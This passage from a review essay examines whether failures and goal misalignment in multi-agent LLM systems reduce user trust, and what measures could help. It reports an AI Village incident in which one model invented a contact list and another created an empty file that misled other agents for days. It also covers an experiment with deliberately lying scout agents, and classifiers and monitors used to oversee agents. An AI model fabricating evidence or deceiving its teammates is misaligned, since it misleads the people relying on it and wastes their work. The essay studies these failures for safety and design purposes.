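Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied the goals more directly. A person searches a series of sites that may contain threats, and an automated adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot protects the person but takes time. If w is the weight that someone gives to health and 1 − w the weight given to time, the cost of each choice in their simulation is

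cost = w × harm + (1 − w) × delay,

where harm is 10 for meeting a threat unprotected and delay is 10 for using the robot.

| | Use the robot | Go in unprotected: threat | Go in unprotected: no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious user (w = 0.7) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Hurried user (w = 0.3) | 7 | 3 | 0 |

An adviser that always recommends going in unprotected suits the hurried user at every site but is misaligned with the cautious user. The cautious user sees the advice turn out badly only at sites with a threat, which made up about 30% of sites in the low-risk simulation and 70% in the high-risk one. This helps explain why misalignment lowered simulated trust only when the risk was high.

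Bhat and colleagues then had 24 students complete three missions, each with 40 sites and threats at 23 of them. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for an adviser that learned the student's priorities and adopted them, 0.45 for one that learned them but kept its own, and 0.42 for one that never learned them. The students' mission results did not differ significantly across advisers, probably because the students had enough information to overrule bad advice. Many users of agent teams would find that harder, since they see only the finished work.

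An adviser that shares a user's goals can still lose the user's trust. In the simulation, an extremely cautious adviser lost the trust of an equally cautious user. The simulation was based on the assumption that people judge advice by its outcome, so precautions looked like a waste of time when no threat appeared.

### High quality without high trust

Klatt and colleagues found limited trust in an agent even though its documents scored well, which suggests that failures are not the main thing keeping trust down. On a scale that covered completeness, consistency and similar qualities, the agent's drafts averaged 89%, while documents that people had written before the company adopted the workflow averaged 58%. Yet participants most often described their trust in the agent's diagrams as "medium", and nobody expressed unconditional trust. Eleven of the thirteen participants rejected the use of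 any agent-written document that no person had reviewed.

The participants had reasons for trusting or distrusting the agent that the scores didn't cover. Four trusted it less at more detailed levels of a design, where it had to guess more. One wanted to see four or five accurate documents before trusting it. Some cared whether the design was any good, but the scale measured only how well the document described it.

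The participants' caution may have been appropriate, since the scored drafts were not the ones they worked on, and a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the drafts scored them. Four participants said they trusted the new workflow less than the old one, but all four were using it for the first time, so some of their distrust might fade with practice. Still, the study makes it risky to read low trust as a sign that agents have failed, because it can also mean that users have not yet seen enough of the agents' work.

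None of these experiments had people judge a team of agents.

| Study | What people judged | Number of agents judged at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Daronnat and colleagues | An aiming assistant | One, though each person met five in turn |
| Halvachi and colleagues | A smart home | One |
| Bhat and colleagues | An adviser, with a drone and an armoured robot that nobody rated | One |
| Klatt and colleagues | A drafting agent under human review | One |

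*Agents of Chaos* involved several agents but did not measure trust. In 2025, *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* found the same imbalance across the field, and little research on how people adjust their trust as they watch an agent behave.

### Does lower trust change what people do?

In the missile game, people who reported less trust took over more often (correlation −0.80). In the smart home, people who trusted the system more were more willing to use it (correlation 0.57). Neither correlation shows that distrust caused the behaviour. An agent that aims badly gives players a reason both to take over and to distrust it, so distrust and takeovers would still be correlated even if trust had no effect on takeovers.

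Bhat and colleagues use a simple model that separates the two influences. If t is a person's trust, between 0 and 1, and p is the chance that the person would have made the recommended choice anyway, then

chance of following the advice = t + (1 − t)p.

Suppose p, the chance that someone with no trust in the adviser follows its advice, is 0.7. If trust falls from 0.65 to 0.42, the chance of following the advice falls only from about 90% to 83%. In the experiment, students followed 89% of the recommendations from the adviser that adopted their priorities and about 70% of those from the adviser that learned nothing. Some of that gap probably arose because students liked the second adviser's recommendations less, which lowers p, rather than because they trusted it less.

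People who distrust an agent can also check its work more while delegating just as much. All thirteen participants in Klatt and colleagues' study said the agent produced first drafts faster, but several described reviewing the drafts as the hard part. One estimated that it would take at least a day to read, understand and correct a document.

Another objection is that if failures destroyed trust, the use of agents would be falling, yet people keep adopting them despite the incidents. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks.

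But usage is a poor measure of trust. A person who used to hand over ten tasks and check two of them might now hand over forty and check every one. Their use has quadrupled while their trust has fallen. New users, who have not yet seen a failure, can also outnumber the disappointed users who leave. The number of registered agents is an even worse measure, since one person can register many.

OpenAI described its agents' coordination and the UK institute announced its own incident in August, after the period that the Codex figure covers. The figure therefore isn't evidence that users heard about those events and kept using agents anyway. It does count against the stronger claim that failures in general have already put people off agents, because any trust users lost in early 2026 was not enough to stop rapid growth.

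### Do teams lose trust differently from single agents?

Even if every premise holds, the argument may not be specific to multi-agent systems. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews about single agents that operate websites for their users. These agents misunderstood instructions, bought the wrong items and sent messages to the wrong people. Users lost trust, some became reluctant to adopt the agents, and others supervised them by hand or ran them on isolated machines. Zhang and colleagues chose posts about things that had gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such experiences are, but it does show that the same sequence of failure, distrust and extra checking occurs with single agents.

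The objection is right that a bad result can reduce trust however many agents produced it. A traveller sent to the wrong hotel has the same problem whether one agent or four made the booking. The objection is also consistent with the experiments, all of which tested a single system and found lower trust.

Failures might be harder for a user to diagnose in a team than in a single agent, where the user at least knows which agent to doubt. When a team miscoordinates, each agent may have done its own job properly, in which case replacing the one that seems at fault won't fix the problem. Failures can also go unnoticed in the handoffs between agents, which the user never sees. These differences would affect how well trust matches performance more than how far trust falls.

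Without a direct comparison, the claim that teams of agents lose more trust than single agents is a guess. To settle part of the question, researchers could show everyone the same ruined trip, tell some people that one agent had planned it and others that a team had, and compare how much trust each group lost. They could also vary the explanation, so that in some versions a message went missing and in others an agent prioritized price.

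### What each premise can bear

| Premise | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|
| The failures are common enough to matter | Strong for costly tasks with connected parts; uncertain for everyday use |
| Users learn of them | Weak as a general claim; it holds for failures that disturb someone or that a company discloses |
| Users cannot tell what was at fault | Fairly strong, but confusion can protect a system as well as damage it |
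| Users then trust the whole system less | Strong for a single system that visibly fails or works against the user; untested for teams of language-model agents |
| Users who trust less delegate less or check more | Moderate; extra checking has better support than falling use |

The argument is weakest on what users learn about the failures, and this weakness changes the conclusion. Users who see a failure probably trust the system less and check it more. When a failure is silent, their trust stays the same or rises, and they continue to be harmed by failures that a simple check would have caught. The evidence therefore better supports a different claim: miscoordination and goal misalignment make users' trust less accurate, and whether it ends up too low or too high depends largely on what users see.

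## Measures that give users better grounds for trust

Users often trust a team of agents too much or too little because they cannot see its failures. A measure can help by making failures rarer, or by making them easier to notice and undo. A measure that makes users more confident without doing either leaves them worse off.

### A shared record for the Fermat proofs

Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how a shared record can prevent miscoordination. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and leaves many obvious steps to the reader. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. This is usually slow. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), a paper on a platform for such work, a community needed about eighteen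 months to formalise a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to the Prove2Me platform.

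Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it, and other agents can query the graph to find unproved pieces that are ready to work on. An agent that has lost track of earlier work can also use the graph to find its place. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so many agents can work at once without editing the same file. People occasionally set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

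The evidence for the graph is a before-and-after comparison on one project. The agents' other software changed at the same time, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement. The run also used about six billion output tokens and produced an unwieldy proof of 13 million lines. Because agents proved each statement in isolation, they often repeated one another's work. According to an assessment Claude wrote after the run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched one in another file word for word. After an update to Lean and its library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. These problems matter to anyone who has to maintain the proof, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know that the theorem is proved.

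The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent had approved based on an argument. Another agent found a counterexample by working through a concrete case before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the review saved the agents time but did not make the final result more certain.

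A second team reproduced the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Martin reported in November 2026 that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long as the first team's. The agents tracked their work in an ordinary database that could handle many simultaneous writes, and each had its own virtual machine. When agents had shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had run out of memory, disk space or processing power.

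This does not show that a database works better than a graph. The second team had a newer model and many more agents. It also started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so much of the problem was already divided up. Nobody has reported how 1,000 agents perform without a shared record.

### Why a checked proof requires so little trust

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, one agent warned its human colleagues that they should still describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately, assuming the statements it depended on were true. Over the next two days, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the proof had contained a gap or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard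 axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, and a second checker, written independently by other programmers, accepted the whole proof.

To judge whether the proof is correct, a reader therefore only has to trust the checkers and the axioms, and confirm that a one-line formal statement means the same as Fermat's theorem. The reader doesn't have to believe anything the agents reported about their work, because a wrong proof would have failed the check even if the agents had miscoordinated badly or tried to cheat.

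A short calculation shows how much a good check can do. Suppose a team's result is right with probability p, and a check accepts every right result but also a fraction e of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted result is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

| Wrong results that the check accepts | Accepted results that are right, if the team is right half the time | Accepted results that are right, if the team is right 90% of the time |
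|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 90% |
| Half | 67% | 95% |
| One in ten | 91% | 99% |
| One in a thousand | 99.9% | 99.99% |

If the check on a team of agents' results is almost perfect, users can depend on the results that pass, even when the team is unreliable. An unreliable team mostly takes longer, because it needs more attempts.

Most tasks have no check that a computer can run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that agents do well at programming partly because a computer can test much of the output. Legal work needs a qualified person to judge it, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with. A computer could confirm that a hotel is within walking distance of a client's office, but only if somebody had written down that condition, and users leave much of what they want unsaid.

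Checking the result also does not reveal what else the agents did. Lean, for example, cannot detect whether an agent damaged someone's files while working on a proof. Martin's team dealt with this risk separately by cutting the agents off from the internet, having a classifier examine every command and file edit before it ran, and using a monitor to review the agents' actions afterwards.

A shared record can spread mistakes if its entries go unchecked. *Risks and Controls* describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although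 people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but a label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have exposed it.

### When a lead agent helps

Putting one agent in charge is a common remedy for miscoordination, but the results are mixed. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, a lead agent helped agents share a token budget but was unnecessary in a software release once the agents had clear instructions about priorities. In Anthropic's game-building trial, making one agent the chief executive changed little.

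*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated one form of authority, the power to send work back. Teams of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote reports on 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. They wrote each report twice, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could only comment in one version, but could order up to two revisions in the other.

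The manager's authority raised token use by 51.5% and did not improve the reports. A panel of five language models rated their usefulness at 4.62 out of 5 with the authority and 4.72 without it. The writer's first drafts were about equally good either way. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer usually kept most of the text and added qualifications, so the final reports had 53% more words such as "may" and "could". The loss of quality was small, and it is less certain than the rise in token use, because two human raters who compared reports on 20 of the laptops had no clear preference.

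Agachan and colleagues propose that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment did not test the first claim, because the only part of the reports that a manager could verify, the laptops' specifications, was almost perfect in both versions.

In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) had three agents answer a question independently and then discuss it under one of three leadership styles. One leader corrected individual answers, another set a common goal and gave each agent a different line of inquiry, and the third chose its approach based on how much the agents disagreed. Kwak tested each style with 12 combinations of model and task. Only two of the 36 results were more accurate than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, and only one of those was also more accurate than a discussion without a leader.

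Kwak suggests that a leader helps only if the first majority is often wrong, the team can find the right answer, and ordinary discussion doesn't lead the team to it. The many null results fit this account, but the evidence that a leader does help under these conditions comes from a single combination of model and task.

These cases suggest that authority helps when the lead makes a decision or applies a check that the team would otherwise lack.

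| Case | What the lead could add | Effect of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | A ranking of everyone's jobs, which no agent had made | Large improvement |
| Software release, every agent has clear instructions about priorities | Very little | Unnecessary |
| Fantasy game | A way to divide a game that nobody had designed | Little difference |
| Laptop reports | An opinion about drafts | Higher cost and no gain |

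This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways. A fairer test would repeat the laptop experiment with reports that contain factual errors, and let the manager order a revision only when a program detects an error. The Fermat team of 1,000 succeeded while working under a lead, but nobody ran the same team without one, so its success doesn't show whether the lead helped.

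A lead also does little about goal misalignment between users. It can decide whose job runs first, but the user whose job waits may have good reason to object. Stated priorities require fewer resources than a lead, but someone still has to set them, and users have to accept that person's authority.

### Agents that check other agents

When no program can check the work, agents can check one another. This could catch both honest mistakes and deliberate deception, but only if the agents can tell whom to believe. Anthropic tested this ability with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. The agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest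 scouts' reports.

In the experiment, an agent received reports from several scouts, one of which lied. The agent could detect the lies because other scouts saw part of what the liar saw. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a strategy of ignoring the liar once contradictions revealed it. If all the scouts had given the same false report, the agent would have had no conflicting report to expose the lie.

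Making agents more suspicious can lead them to reject a teammate who is right. In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, the group had to believe a member whose private fact contradicted the apparent consensus. The lying scout in the other experiment also disagreed with the other sources, so an agent that always sides with the majority will reject both the scout's lie and the colleague's decisive fact. An agent that readily believes dissenters will accept both.

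*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew which member was the expert, because they compromised between views instead of using the expert's knowledge. Compromising also made them harder to mislead with hostile input.

A better response is to investigate the disagreement. If only the calendar agent objects to a hotel, the other agents can ask what information it has and compare the hotel's address with the client's. Anthropic points out that human institutions also treat sources differently according to their circumstances. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from their testimony, but they protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and often have no reputation to lose.

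Investigating every disagreement would be expensive, so an agent also has to judge when a check is worth its cost. The rules of Chu and Huang's October 2026 benchmark specify how partners behave and what each action costs. In one scenario, testing a junior source cost 0.30 units and would save 0.046 units on average. GPT-5.6 Sol declined the test, and the other six models ran it. In one group of scenarios, nearly all the unneeded checks were of a partner whose performance was not going to change, so the result would stay valid but was not worth the cost.

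Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of situations that differed in the partner's history or in the rules governing its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 was always right about whether to change its choice between the two situations, but it made the best choice in both in only 86% of the pairs. In a smaller test, giving the models the exact probabilities corrected some errors and caused others, so a better estimate of a partner's reliability is not always enough to ensure a good choice.

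GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a current model can make good decisions when it is given the rules. Agents in real teams rarely have information on how often a partner fails or how much harm a mistake would do, so good decisions will probably be harder for them. A user who pays for agents to check one another may get fewer errors, but may also pay for many checks that could not have changed anything.

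### What users see and what they can undo

Users could catch some failures themselves if they saw more than the finished result. Scibelli and colleagues propose a design framework called HAX, short for Human-AI-Experience, based on five principles: control, clarity, recovery, collaboration and traceability. They match these principles to stages of the agents' work. Applied to their example of the failed trip, the proposals might look like this:

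| Stage | What HAX would show the user | In the failed trip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents act | Goals, planned actions and assumptions, for approval | The budget agent may change the hotel to save money |
| While they weigh options | Reasons, trade-offs and confidence | The cheaper hotel is an hour from the client |
| When they disagree | Conflicts and overrides, with ways to correct them | The calendar still relies on the first hotel |
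| While they carry out the plan | Progress, a log and a way to reverse steps | An option to restore the first booking |

The first two stages could reveal a misaligned goal before it does harm, and the last two could expose miscoordination. HAX also includes a software kit that makes agents present information only by filling in predefined parts of the interface. Scibelli and colleagues developed the principles with help from more than 40 experts, but did not test whether users of such an interface catch more failures.

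Undoing a mistake is also harder than the table suggests. The first hotel may have sold the room to someone else. If the user restores only the hotel booking after the calendar agent has adjusted to the new one, the booking and the calendar will conflict again. *Risks and Controls* recommends saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an organisation can return the agents to the last known good state. Restoring a checkpoint can repair the organisation's own records, but it cannot recall an email or force a hotel to reopen a booking.

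In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people who planned a task jointly with a multi-agent system. Their prototype drew the plan as a graph that showed each subtask, the agent assigned to it and the information it needed from other subtasks. Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory corrected faulty plans with two versions of the tool. The basic version let them edit single steps or comment on the whole plan. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split steps with a language model's help.

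He et al. expected the advanced tools to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better ones with the basic tools. With the advanced tools, however, merging and splitting steps took less mental effort than editing them by hand, and commenting on a selected part reduced the number of exchanges with the system.

A separate test on arithmetic tasks suggests why local corrections can go wrong. When a language model revised the whole plan, the corrected plan gave the right answer 84% of the time. When the model was given only the selected part to revise, the figure fell to about 55%. Showing it the rest of the plan raised the figure to 66%. A local correction can fail for the same reason as a team of agents, because the new part has to fit parts that the model making the change has not been shown.

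As participants gained experience with the model-assisted tools, they trusted them more and checked them less. Early on they examined intermediate results carefully, but later they accepted results that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue in sessions that lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours. This is a risk for any design that relies on users to inspect the agents' work, because users may stop reading the information displayed. The study was small, and because both versions displayed the plan, it did not test whether people who see a plan do better than people who see only the answer.

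### Testing the whole team and naming who is responsible

Organisations can do much of this work before users see the system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, even inside one organisation. They recommend testing the agents together in stages, starting with simulations and moving gradually to settings where a failure could do more harm.

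*Risks and Controls*, which the same institute prepared for the Australian government and published in August 2026, gives more detail. Testers start with a few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions in an isolated environment, then expand both as their confidence grows. They also deliberately introduce faults, such as a missing helper, a corrupted message or a late reply, and watch whether the team contains the problem or makes it worse. For the travel agents, testers could delay the notice of a hotel change and see whether the calendar agent still schedules the meeting. To test for goal misalignment, they could make the cheapest hotel the one furthest from the client.

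Such tests take many runs because agents can behave differently each time. Even if the test cases were typical of real use, a team of agents would have to complete about 300 runs without a failure before testers could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Reid and colleagues stress validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A team that passes in a simple simulation may still fail in a real office, where the tools, tasks and other agents keep changing.

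People who review the agents' work need testing too. *Risks and Controls* recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, leaving low-risk and reversible actions to automatic rules, and secretly adding known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. The share they catch is an estimate of d, the catch rate in the earlier delegation rule. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 0.6. A $20 review that might prevent a $500 loss is then worthwhile only if more than about 6.7% of trips fail, compared with 4% for a perfect review. Reviewers also need the authority to stop the agents and reverse their actions.

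The Australian report also recommends naming in advance a person responsible for each agent. Users then have someone who must answer for a failure, even when no single agent caused it. An organisation cannot shift that responsibility to the agents, because they cannot be held liable. Naming a person takes staff time and does not directly prevent failures.

How much an organisation can do depends on who controls the agents. The 2025 report covers only agents under one organisation, which can test the whole team, set every agent's permissions and shut all of them down. The 2026 report adds two other settings:

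- **Several organisations under shared rules.** Each controls only its own agents, so they need to agree on matters such as message formats, identities and liability. Whoever runs the shared service can enforce some rules on everyone, much as the ordering service did when it made agents read their messages first.
- **Open environments.** No central body governs the agents. An organisation has to treat unfamiliar agents with distrust, verify each interaction and limit what its own agents can do.

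A company's system can start dealing with outside agents without the company noticing. If the company builds a booking service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the service deals with an agent the company has never tested and cannot shut down. The company's internal tests are still valid for its own agents, but they no longer cover the whole system.

Most of these recommendations rest on earlier research, established risk management practices and conversations with industry. Neither report includes an experiment measuring how much its recommendations reduce failures or improve users' trust.

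### Telling real safeguards from reassurance

Any sign that the work is sound, such as an explanation or an approval, is useful only if it appears less often when the work is wrong. Suppose 90% of a system's trips succeed. If the agents' explanations are equally convincing whether a trip succeeds or fails, a user who reads one should still expect a 90% chance of success. If the explanations are convincing for every successful trip but only one in ten failed trips, then by the earlier formula for checks, a user who reads a convincing one should expect about a 99% chance.

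The same feature can therefore be a real safeguard in one system and mere reassurance in another.

| Feature | Gives better grounds for trust if | Only reassures if |
|---|---|---|
| A "checked" label | Someone compared the whole result with the user's request | It means only that each agent finished its part |
| Agreement between agents | They used independent evidence | They repeated one source or share the same blind spots |
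| An explanation | The user can compare it with bookings and other records | It sounds equally convincing when the work is wrong |
| Human approval | Reviewers catch planted errors and can stop the work | They approve almost everything out of habit |
| An undo button | It restores everything that depended on the mistake | It changes one record and leaves the others as they were |

*Risks and Controls* warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows, although reading it is still one of the best available ways to monitor an agent. Explanations should therefore include evidence that users can check. For example, an agent that chooses a hotel because it is near a client should link to both addresses instead of only describing the location as convenient.

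Researchers could test a feature by showing people a mix of successful and failed trips, with and without the feature, and asking how much they would rely on each. If the feature raises trust equally in both kinds of trip, it only reassures users. If it lowers trust in the failed trips and leaves trust in the successful ones unchanged, it helps users tell the two apart, but a company that judged it by average trust alone would remove it because that average has fallen.
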